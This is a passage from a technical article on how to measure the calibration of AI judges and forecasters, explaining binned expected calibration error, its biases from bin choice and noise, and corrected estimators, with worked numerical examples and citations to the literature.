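# Flaws of binned calibration error, and better ways to audit AI judges and forecasters

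## Calibration and how the binned error is computed

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster. Of all the events to which the forecaster gives a 30 percent probability, 30 percent should occur in the long run. The same test applies to any probabilistic judge, meaning any person or system that gives a probability to a yes-or-no claim. Many such judges are now AI models that grade other models' answers, rate their own answers, or forecast events.

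Most AI papers summarize calibration with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of its claims that came true, and averages the gaps. The best possible value is zero. ECE is easy to compute, but it depends on the choice of bins as well as on the judge.

Let p be the stated probability and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A judge is calibrated if E[Y | p = v] = v for every value v that it uses. This means that among all claims the judge gives probability v, a fraction v turn out to be true.

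An AI judge is a model that grades answers and states how probable it is that each is correct. If it gives 0.8 to 500 answers, about 400 of them should be correct. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) applies this test to language models that mark students' work, where the probability is for the mark being right. A forecaster gives probabilities to future events, such as "the bill will pass by June". If an AI forecaster gives 0.4 to 200 events, about 80 of them should happen. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes ECE the same way, as a check on whether the model is correct 40% of the time when it states 40% confidence. A single prediction is little evidence about calibration, because even a calibrated judge will sometimes give 0.8 to a wrong answer.

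### What calibration leaves out

People often confuse calibration with resolution, or with accuracy after a cut-off is applied. A hypothetical AI judge that grades ten answers will help distinguish the three.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
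| Correct? | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Six of the ten answers are correct, so the base rate, the overall share of claims that turn out true, is 0.6.

To measure accuracy, the evaluator picks a cut-off, usually 0.5, treats every prediction above it as a yes and the rest as a no, and counts how many are right. In this example, seven out of ten are right. Only the side of the cut-off matters, so predictions of 0.55 and 0.96 count the same. Accuracy can therefore improve while calibration gets worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. The older, five-layer classifier had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The newer, 110-layer classifier was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

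Resolution is how far a judge's predictions separate claims with different actual frequencies. A judge that gave 0.6 to all ten answers would match the base rate but have no resolution. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes such a forecaster as well calibrated but "clearly useless". A judge that gave 0.1 to every correct answer and 0.9 to every wrong one would have very poor calibration but perfect resolution, since anyone who knew its habit could tell from its predictions which answers were correct. Meteorologists have long treated calibration and resolution as separate qualities. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which publishes a guide to methods for checking forecasts, lists reliability (the meteorologists' word for calibration), resolution and accuracy as separate attributes.

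The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. Recalibration applies a fitted map to a judge's probabilities so that they better match observed frequencies. The map can change 0.1 to 1 and 0.9 to 0, but if the judge gave many claims a probability of 0.6, the map assigns them all the same new value and so cannot separate the true claims from the false ones.

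AI papers usually measure separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as one half, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) specifies. The table above holds 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer has the higher probability in 18 of them. AUROC is therefore 0.75, while random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding 0.03 to every prediction in the table would leave it at 0.75. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC cannot detect this kind of uniform overconfidence. A high AUROC does require true claims to get higher probabilities than false ones, so the perverse judge with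 its 0.1s and 0.9s has full resolution but an AUROC of zero.

A classifier can rank cases almost perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. In a simulation in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014), one classifier had an AUROC of 1.00, to two decimals, and an ECE of 0.14. Four of the five recalibration methods tested reduced the ECE to 0.01 or less, and the AUROC stayed at 1.00. Confidence can also be well calibrated on average but fail to separate successes from failures, which is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how language models state confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC beside its calibration figures.

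### The true error and its binned estimate

When a judge is not perfectly calibrated, the natural question is by how much it misses. The true calibration error is

E| E[Y | p] − p |

E[Y | p] is the share of claims that are true among those the judge assigns probability p. Subtracting p gives the judge's error at that probability, and the absolute value bars remove its sign. The outer E averages over the whole population of claims, so probabilities the judge uses often carry more weight.

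Suppose a judge outputs only two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.8. It assigns 0.3 to 40% of claims, and 20% of those are true, a gap of 0.10. It assigns 0.8 to the other 60%, and 65% of those are true, a gap of 0.15. The true calibration error, calculated without bins, is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13.

When the stated probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, almost every value in a finite sample occurs only once, so the "share true" at that value can only be 0 or 1. The formula then averages the distance between each prediction and its outcome. For the ten graded answers, this gives 0.351, but most of that has nothing to do with calibration. A perfectly calibrated judge would score about 0.5 if it stated probabilities close to 0.5, such as 0.47 and 0.51. Guo and colleagues note more generally that nobody can compute the conditional probability from finitely many samples when confidence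 is continuous.

Binning is the usual way round this. The evaluator pools predictions of similar size and treats each pool as if it were a single value:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · | oₖ − eₖ |

Here n is the number of predictions, nₖ is the number in bin k, oₖ is the share of claims in that bin that are true, and eₖ is the mean of the probabilities stated in that bin, not the bin's midpoint.

For the ten answers, five bins of width 0.2 give the following.

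| Bin | Predictions | Mean stated | Share correct | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 of 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 of 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.84, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 |

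The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.195, so the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies of their bins by about 20 percentage points on average. Ten claims are far too few to conclude that the judge is miscalibrated. The judge's probabilities are too low in the second and third bins and too high in the other three. Without the absolute values, these errors would nearly cancel, because the mean prediction over all ten answers is 0.625 and the base rate is 0.6.

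Guo and colleagues define each bin to include its upper edge and exclude its lower one, so a prediction of exactly 0.2 belongs to the bottom bin and a prediction of exactly 0 belongs to no bin. This doesn't matter for a classifier's confidence in its most likely answer, which cannot be 0. But it can cause errors in code that evaluates an AI judge, which may well give a probability of 0 that an answer is correct.

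### Variants of the same number

The bins above are equal-width bins, which cover equal ranges of probability. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of predictions instead, so none is empty. Five equal-mass bins put the ten answers in pairs, from (0.10, 0.25) up to (0.92, 0.96), and the ECE becomes 0.269. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 study of tissue images from several hospitals, uses equal-mass bins because equal-width ones leave high-confidence bins empty when one class is much rarer than the other. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues named an equal-mass version adaptive calibration error (ACE).

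Evaluators can also square each gap, average the squares with the same weights and take the square root, which makes large gaps count for more. For the equal-width bins, this gives 0.215. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a short set of course notes from the University of Washington, proves that ECE can never exceed this root. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap alone, which here is 0.45 and comes from a bin with a single answer. The version preferred in the course notes multiplies each gap by its bin's weight before taking the maximum. The largest weighted gap is 0.06, from the top bin, which has four answers. Two papers that both report an "MCE" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

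When there are more than two possible answers, a model gives a probability for each, but the calculation usually uses only the highest, called the top-answer confidence. This is treated as the probability that the model's first choice is right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine samples that a model labels cat, dog or toad. For a sample with probabilities 0.78, 0.12 and 0.10, the calculation uses only the 0.78 and the fact that the first choice was correct. Five equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.104, and the lowest bin must be empty because the largest of three probabilities cannot be below one third. Nixon and colleagues object that this method ignores every other probability, although a physician may care a good deal about the second most likely disease. They instead compute the error for each class separately and average over the classes.

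Using top-answer confidence can change the ECE even for yes-or-no claims. Answer A above has a 0.10 probability of being correct, which is equivalent to a verdict of "incorrect" with confidence 0.90. If an evaluator converts all ten predictions to verdicts with top-answer confidence, the equal-width ECE drops from 0.195 to 0.175, even though the data are the same.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the stated probability, so perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The stated probabilities are too high in bins below the diagonal and too low in bins above it.

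### Brier score and log loss

Two other scores appear beside ECE in most papers, and neither needs bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss, which machine-learning papers also call negative log likelihood or cross-entropy, is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened:

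Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. The ten answers give a Brier score of 0.199 and a log loss of 0.580, while a judge that stated 0.6 every time would get 0.240 and 0.673. Well over a third of the Brier score comes from answer H, which was wrong although the judge gave it a probability of 0.88. The Brier score for a single claim is at most 1, but log loss is infinite if a judge gives probability 0 to something that happens. Both scores reflect resolution as well as calibration, and a judge gets the best expected score on either by reporting its real probability.

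### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". His version summed the squared error over both "rain" and "no rain", so for yes-or-no events it is twice the modern value and ranges from 0 to 2. The article also has something close to a binned calibration table, in which Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes, each about 0.2 wide, and listed the observed proportion of rain for each class. He added that this comparison was not enough without knowing how often forecasts fell in each class. ECE now uses these frequencies as weights.

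The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into terms for uncertainty, reliability and resolution in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). In 1982 Dawid cited work by Murphy and Robert Winkler showing that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg then developed a general mathematical framework for comparing forecasters. They assumed that a forecaster picks each probability from a fixed, finite list, so one can count outcomes at each value without bins.

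Machine-learning classifiers produce no such list. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced ECE and MCE under those names in 2014 to test recalibration methods, using yes-or-no outcomes and ten bins. Later papers cite the version in their *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). There, the predictions "are sorted and partitioned" into a fixed number of bins, but the definition does not specify whether the bins have equal width or equal mass, an ambiguity that Nixon and colleagues noted.

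Most of the field took its conventions from Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 used equal-width bins and top-answer confidence, made ECE their main measure, and reported their results with 15 bins. Their finding that modern networks were badly overconfident drew wide attention, and ECE spread with it, well beyond image recognition. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (2022), on a contest to trace engineered DNA to its laboratory of origin, explicitly adopted the 15 bins. Practice has never been quite uniform, though. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* also cites Guo and colleagues for its binning but uses ten bins. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested 14 models as judges, reported ECE together with ACE, MCE, the Brier score and log loss.

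## How bins distort the measured error

The ten graded answers from the previous section have an ECE of 0.195 with five equal-width bins. On the same data, one bin gives 0.025, two bins give 0.085 and ten bins give 0.319. Binned ECE can be lower than the true calibration error because errors inside a bin cancel, or higher because chance variation in the outcomes looks like miscalibration. It can also change abruptly when predictions cross a bin edge.

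### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.62 to half of its claims and 0.78 to the other half. If 77% of the first group and 63% of the second are true, the judge is 15 percentage points too low at 0.62 and 15 points too high at 0.78, so its true calibration error is 0.15. But with five equal-width bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where the mean stated probability and the share of true claims are both 0.70. The ECE is therefore zero, however many claims the evaluator collects. Ten bins separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.15.

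With unlimited data, this kind of cancellation can only lower the result. Let r(v) = E[Y | p = v] − v be the judge's error at probability v. The gap in a bin is the absolute value of the average of r over that bin, while the bin's share of the true error is the average of |r|. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values:

| E[r(p) | p in bin k] | ≤ E[ |r(p)| | p in bin k ]

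Taking the weighted sum over bins shows that the binned error is at most the true error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves this for squared gaps and other powers too, and shows that splitting bins into smaller ones never lowers the binned error when data are unlimited. The binned error equals the true error when r keeps the same sign throughout each bin, because no gaps cancel. Binning therefore does not understate the error of a judge that is overconfident everywhere.

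Kumar and colleagues also show how much error cancellation can hide. For any set of bins, they construct a judge whose predictions are spread evenly over a very narrow range around 0.5. In each bin, the claims with the lowest predictions are true and the rest are false, with the cutoff chosen so that the share of true claims equals the bin's mean prediction. If the mean is 0.5, for example, the lower half of the claims are true. The binned error is then exactly 0. Yet at each single probability the claims are either all true or all false, so the true error is at least 0.49. The example is contrived, since it requires a judge built to fit the evaluator's bins.

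A milder version of this problem needs only an error that changes sign often. In an example from *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), the stated probability alternates between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, completing 25 cycles over the range of predictions. The true squared calibration error is 0.04, but the paper's bound implies that ten bins can show an error of at most 0.016.

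Real judges seldom have errors that swing back and forth like this, and an error that changes sign only once can cancel in only one bin. Cancellation is a bigger concern after recalibration, because the fitted map removes any general overconfidence and leaves scores that tend to be too high in some places and too low in others. Kumar and colleagues tested this with an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used another 5,000 to set equal-mass bins, and measured the error on the last 25,000. The error (the square root of the average squared gap) was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. The same trend appeared on the smaller CIFAR-10 image set, but when they used absolute gaps instead of squared ones, the error bars there were too wide for a conclusion. Such a rise alone doesn't prove cancellation,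 because finer bins also add noise.

### Noise that absolute values cannot average out

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives probabilities close to 0.75 to 20 claims. On average 15 will be true, but 13 or 17 would not be unusual. In repeated samples, the share of true claims differs from 0.75 by about 0.08 on average. The positive and negative differences would cancel if the evaluator kept their signs, but ECE takes absolute values before averaging, so every chance difference adds to the measured error.

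We can calculate the size of this effect for a perfectly calibrated judge. Suppose the judge's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and n items are divided into B equal-mass bins of m = n/B items each.

1. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). In a bin where the probabilities are all close to p, the difference between the share of true claims and the mean prediction therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/m).
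2. If m is not too small, this difference is roughly normally distributed. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
3. ECE averages these absolute differences over the bins. For evenly spread probabilities, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is π/8, or about 0.39.

Multiplying these together, with m replaced by n/B, gives

Expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × (π/8) × √(B/n) ≈ 0.31 × √(B/n)

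The table gives this expected value for a judge whose true calibration error is zero.

| Items | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An ECE of 0.07 on 200 items in ten bins is thus no evidence of miscalibration. Halving the expected value takes four times as many items or a quarter as many bins. The constant rises to 0.40 for a judge that always gives probabilities near 0.5, and is lower for one that mostly gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

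The formula works well even for the ten graded answers. With five equal-mass bins, it predicts an ECE of 0.22 for a perfectly calibrated judge, and an exact calculation from the ten stated probabilities also gives 0.22. The measured ECE was 0.269, so most of it could be noise.

Chatterjee and Barber derive an exact result for squared gaps, equal-width bins and the same even spread of predictions. Apart from a small correction for empty bins, the expected value is B/(6n), where 1/6 is the average of p(1 − p). For 200 items in ten bins, this is 0.0083, and its square root is 0.09.

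This noise makes it unfair to compare ECEs from test sets of different sizes. Suppose an AI judge is perfectly calibrated in two languages, and an evaluator has 2,000 graded answers in one and 200 in the other. With ten bins, the expected ECEs are 0.02 and 0.07, and the evaluator could easily mistake the difference for worse calibration in the second language.

The bias arises because ECE uses the same sample to estimate the actual frequencies and to measure the distance to those estimates. As *V-ECE* (2026) explains, any error in the estimates therefore inflates the distance.

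Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, then generated artificial test sets from the curves, so they knew the true error. For one perfectly calibrated model, they drew a million samples of 200 items each and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true error grew, because noise raises a large gap in a bin about as often as it lowers it, but can only raise a gap of zero.

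Roelofs and colleagues also found that equal-mass bins gave less biased results than equal-width ones. The classifiers were usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most items in the top bin and left the lower bins with a few items each.

Small test sets therefore cannot reliably reveal small calibration errors. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test that would wrongly flag a perfectly calibrated model 5% of the time. The test needed more than 10,000 items to reliably detect a true error of 2 percentage points, and with fewer than 500 items it reliably detected only errors above 10 points. This held for both the usual ECE and their own less biased estimator, although theirs missed fewer miscalibrated models. Corrected estimators can subtract much of the expected noise, but the uncertainty from a small sample remains.

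### The trade-off in the number of bins

More bins mean less cancellation but more noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put a limit on the sum of the two effects. They assume that the predictions vary continuously and that the actual frequency does not change too fast with the stated probability. If two predictions differ by d, the actual frequencies may differ by at most L × d for some constant L. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between ECE and the true error is then at most

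(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

The first term accounts for the loss from pooling different predictions, which shrinks as bins are added, and the second accounts for noise, which grows. Their sum is smallest when the number of bins, B, grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of items, n. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so an evaluator needs eight times as many items to halve it. Equal-mass bins have a more complicated bound with the same rates. Binning cannot improve on this rate even when the actual frequencies follow a smoother curve, although other methods could use that smoothness to do better.

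The bound is much too loose to use as an error bar. With 200 items, ten bins and L = 1, it allows a distance of 0.46, but the noise in the example above adds only 0.07. The bound is more useful as a guide to how the number of bins should grow with the size of the test set.

Futami and Fujisawa also show that the expected ECE is never below the binned error that unlimited data would give, and that binned error is never above the true calibration error. A reported ECE of 0.05, for example, could therefore be higher or lower than the true error.

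The best number of bins also depends on the shape of the error, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives an example with forecasts of a continuous quantity, where calibration means that outcomes fall evenly across the forecast's percentiles. The outcomes instead follow a wave with 50 cycles, and the true error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin holds exactly one cycle, so the measured error with unlimited data is zero. With 303 bins, it is about 0.12. For 5,000 items, 303 is also the most bins a test can use while keeping the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates to 10% or less. For a judge that is slightly overconfident everywhere, that many bins would add noise without uncovering anything.

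### Jumps at the edge of a bin

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two claims. The false one gets probability 1/2 − e and the true one gets 1/2 + e, where e is a tiny positive number such as 0.001.

Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.499 and a true claim 0.501. With an even number of equal-width bins, 1/2 is an edge, so the two claims fall into different bins. Each bin has a gap of 0.499 between prediction and outcome, so the ECE is 0.499. With an odd number of bins, both claims fall into the central bin, unless the bins are extremely narrow. The mean prediction and the share of true claims are then both 1/2, so the ECE is 0. An evaluator who switched from ten bins to eleven would therefore judge the same predictions perfectly calibrated instead of badly calibrated.

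The true calibration error jumps too, even though it uses no bins. When e = 0, the judge gives 1/2 to both claims, half of them are true, and the true error is 0. For any e above 0, however small, the two predictions differ. Claims at 1/2 − e are never true and claims at 1/2 + e are always true, so the true error is 1/2 − e. Changing each prediction by 0.001 therefore moves the true error from 0 to 0.499.

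The high value is correct under the definition, since a judge should not give 0.499 to claims that are never true. But it is a misleading measure of how far the judge is from calibration, because rounding its predictions to two decimals would make it perfectly calibrated. Measures without such jumps rate this judge as almost calibrated.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly where the true calibration error jumps. Suppose every item has an actual probability, given everything there is to know about it. If a judge's true calibration error equals the average distance between its predictions and these actual probabilities, the error doesn't jump there. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small change in the predictions can make it jump. In the two-item example with e = 0, the calibration error is 0, but the predictions are on average 1/2 away from the actual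 probabilities of 0 and 1, so the error can jump.

With finitely many possible items, the error can jump only if the judge gives at least two of them exactly the same probability. Such ties would be very rare if predictions were arbitrary real numbers. But when items vary continuously, the error can jump even for a judge that never repeats a prediction.

### Evidence that the bins change conclusions

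Changing the number of bins can change which of two judges looks better, because binning does not shift every judge's ECE by the same amount. With unlimited data, the judge that uses only 0.62 and 0.78 has an ECE of 0 with five bins and 0.15 with ten. A judge that is always 0.05 too high has an ECE of 0.05 in both cases.

Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods for a CIFAR-10 classifier by calibration error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was only 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins and 0.59 for those with equal-mass bins. Błasiok and colleagues cite this work and a later study as cases where the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

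A biased measure can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three methods for each of their ten classifiers. They got the method with the lowest estimated true error in three cases with ECE and in seven with their own estimator. The comparison somewhat favors their estimator, because they estimated the true error from fitted curves that always rise with confidence, and their estimator also assumes this rise.

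Medicine has long had a similar problem with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which dates from 1980. The test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, compares expected with observed events in each group, and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. The grouping follows convention, which *Testing Calibration of Cox Survival Models at Extremes of Event Risk* describes as ten risk groups, merged where a group would have fewer than five expected events.

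*Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, a study of kidney injury in patients with sepsis, notes that the test's result depends on the number of groups and the sample size. The study's model passed the test on the patients used to build it (p = 0.11) but failed on the validation patients (p = 0.002). The study still concluded that the model was adequately calibrated, partly because its calibration curve looked acceptable and because the test can flag minor deviations.

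Several recent papers have checked their own results against the choice of bins, and their conclusions held:

- *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared the calibration of two language models across languages with 5 to 25 bins. Both were much worse calibrated outside English for every number of bins. With ten or more bins, the non-English error of one model stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and that of the other between 26.8% and 28.3%.
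- *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on models that label every pixel of an image, found the same ranking of recalibration methods with 20 to 50 bins.
- *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested the confidence scores of a model called Laya under five binning rules. The ECE of the original scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, and two recalibration methods stayed in the same order below it.

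These results do not contradict Nixon and colleagues. Errors of 23% are far larger than the noise in a reasonably sized test set, and segmentation produces a prediction for every pixel, so its bins hold plenty of data. Small differences are less reliable. In the Laya test, the gap between the two recalibration methods was 0.031 with five equal-width bins but 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins. An evaluator can easily recompute ECE under several binning rules to see whether the ranking of methods changes, though a stable ranking does not show that any of the values is close to the true error.

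### How much the jumps matter in practice

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that the jumps in binned ECE do not make it unreliable. To test this, they built a continuous version of the true error, called logit-smoothed ECE, and compared it with binned ECE on real models.

The smoothed version converts each prediction p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), adds a small random number, and converts the result back to a probability. It then measures the calibration error of these noisy predictions. It estimates the actual frequency at a given value by averaging the outcomes, with the most weight on items with nearby logits. The random numbers make predictions of 1/2 − e and 1/2 + e overlap, so the measured error no longer jumps when e moves away from 0.

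On 1,000 samples from the two-item example, binned ECE swung between about 0 and about 1/2 as the number of bins went from 1 to 100. The smoothed version stayed near zero except when the added noise was large. For three real classifiers on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, binned ECE hardly changed between 1 and 100 bins. The smoothed version followed it closely, and the same model ranked first on both measures throughout. On ImageNet, the two measures were nearly identical for all six models tested. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that randomness in the data and in training keeps real models away from the points where ECE jumps.

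This is good evidence that jumps do not distort published ECEs for image classifiers with large test sets. Chidambaram and colleagues say their comparison is not comprehensive and do not claim that their measure is better than alternatives. We can also learn little about noise from the agreement between the two measures, because both take absolute differences from frequencies estimated on the same data, so a small sample would inflate both.

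AI judges that state their confidence in words or numbers are different because they repeat the same few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave exactly 90 in 36% of cases.

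With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 lies exactly on an edge, so where more than a third of the answers go depends on how the code handles edges. If bins include their upper edge, answers at 0.90 fall into a lower bin than those at 0.95. If bins include their lower edge, the two groups share a bin and their errors can cancel. With so few distinct values, an evaluator can often do without bins and compare the stated probability with the observed frequency at each common value.

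## Corrected estimators and the limit on what any estimator can do

Several estimators of the true calibration error correct some of the distortions of binned ECE. The simplest uses equal-mass bins, which Roelofs and colleagues found to be less biased than equal-width bins. Each bin is still noisy, though, and errors can still cancel within it.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the usual way of splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty overestimates miscalibration, and that no split is completely free of bias. They and Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, proposed corrections that reduce the bias. For squared gaps, the version that Kumar and colleagues analyze is

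Corrected squared error = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · [ (oₖ − eₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ) / (nₖ − 1) ]

The first term in the brackets is the usual squared gap, and the second is an estimate of how much noise inflates it on average. If a fraction a of the claims in a bin are true in the long run, this inflation equals the variance of the observed share oₖ, which is a(1 − a)/nₖ. The evaluator does not know a, but oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1) has the same expected value.

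For the ten graded answers in five equal-mass bins, the average squared gap is 0.101 and the estimated noise is 0.100, which leaves 0.001. Almost all the measured error could therefore be noise, although an estimate from ten answers is very uncertain. The formula divides by zero when a bin holds a single item, as two of the five equal-width bins do.

The corrected value can also be negative. For a perfectly calibrated judge it averages zero, so it has to be negative in some samples. An evaluator who reports negative values as zero brings back part of the bias.

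Kumar and colleagues proved that the corrected estimate needs fewer items to get within 50% of the binned squared error. The number it needs grows roughly in proportion to √B, where B is the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected estimate needs grows roughly in proportion to B. The corrected estimate needs fewer because the errors left in the bins have both signs and partly cancel in the sum. Going from 25 to 100 bins therefore roughly doubles the number of items needed with the correction and quadruples it without. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 bins, the corrected estimate was much closer than the uncorrected one to the error on the full test set. With ten bins the results were mixed, though the correction avoided very bad estimates.

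No simple formula gives the noise in ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a new share of true claims for each bin from a normal distribution centered on the observed share, recompute the ECE many times, and subtract the average increase from the measured ECE. This gave better estimates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they have no proof that it always does.

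For a perfectly calibrated judge, the simulation corrects too little. The simulated gaps contain noise from both the real sample and the simulation, so they are about √2 times as large as the measured gaps. The subtraction therefore removes only about 41% (√2 − 1) of the bias. With 200 items in ten bins, the judge's expected ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.04, when it should be 0.

Subtracting noise does nothing about cancellation, so the corrected estimate can still be far below the true error.

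### Choosing the number of bins from the data

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the sweep, a method for picking the number of bins. The evaluator starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time, as long as the share of true claims never falls from one bin to the next. The evaluator then computes the ECE with the last number of bins that passed. The method assumes that claims with higher stated probabilities are true at least as often as claims with lower ones, so a fall must be noise and a sign that the bins have become too small. Roelofs and colleagues argue that the assumption should hold for classifiers trained in the usual way, by maximizing likelihood.

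With two bins, the shares for the ten graded answers are 0.4 and 0.8. With three bins of four, three and three answers, they are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67. With four bins of three, three, two and two answers, they are 0.33, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, so the sweep stops at three bins. The ECE is then 0.175, compared with 0.269 for five equal-mass bins.

In simulations modeled on ten image classifiers, the sweep was off by 0.35 percentage points on average and the noise-subtracting estimator by 0.50, both with equal-mass bins. The sweep's advantage was largest in small samples. But accuracy rose with confidence in every simulation, as the sweep assumes. For perfectly calibrated models, the noise-subtracting estimator had the smaller bias. The best number of bins for such models is four or fewer, and the sweep tends to choose more. So the better choice depends on how miscalibrated the evaluator expects the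 judge to be. Both estimators were less biased than ordinary ECE with equal-width bins.

The sweep can fail badly when the assumption is wrong. The judge from the previous section that uses only 0.62 and 0.78 has a falling curve, because its claims at 0.62 are true more often than its claims at 0.78. With enough data, the sweep rejects the two-bin split and pools everything into one bin. The errors then cancel, and the estimated ECE is about zero instead of 0.15.

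### Multiplying neighboring residuals

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins altogether with an estimator called rankECE. It aims at the true squared calibration error, the average of r(p)², where r(v) is again the judge's error at probability v. The evaluator sorts the predictions from lowest to highest, subtracts each prediction from its outcome to get a residual, multiplies each residual by the next one, and divides the sum of the products by n:

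rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

To see why this works, suppose a judge gives 0.7 to claims that are true half the time. Its error at 0.7 is −0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. Each residual is 0.3 if the claim is true and −0.7 if it is false. Squaring a single residual gives 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29 on average, which is the squared error plus 0.25 of noise. Multiplying the residuals of two independent claims at 0.7 gives 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.49 − 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.04 on average, because both claims are true a quarter of the time, both are false a quarter of the time, and they differ half the time. The extra 0.25 disappears because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, here (−0.2) × (−0.2).

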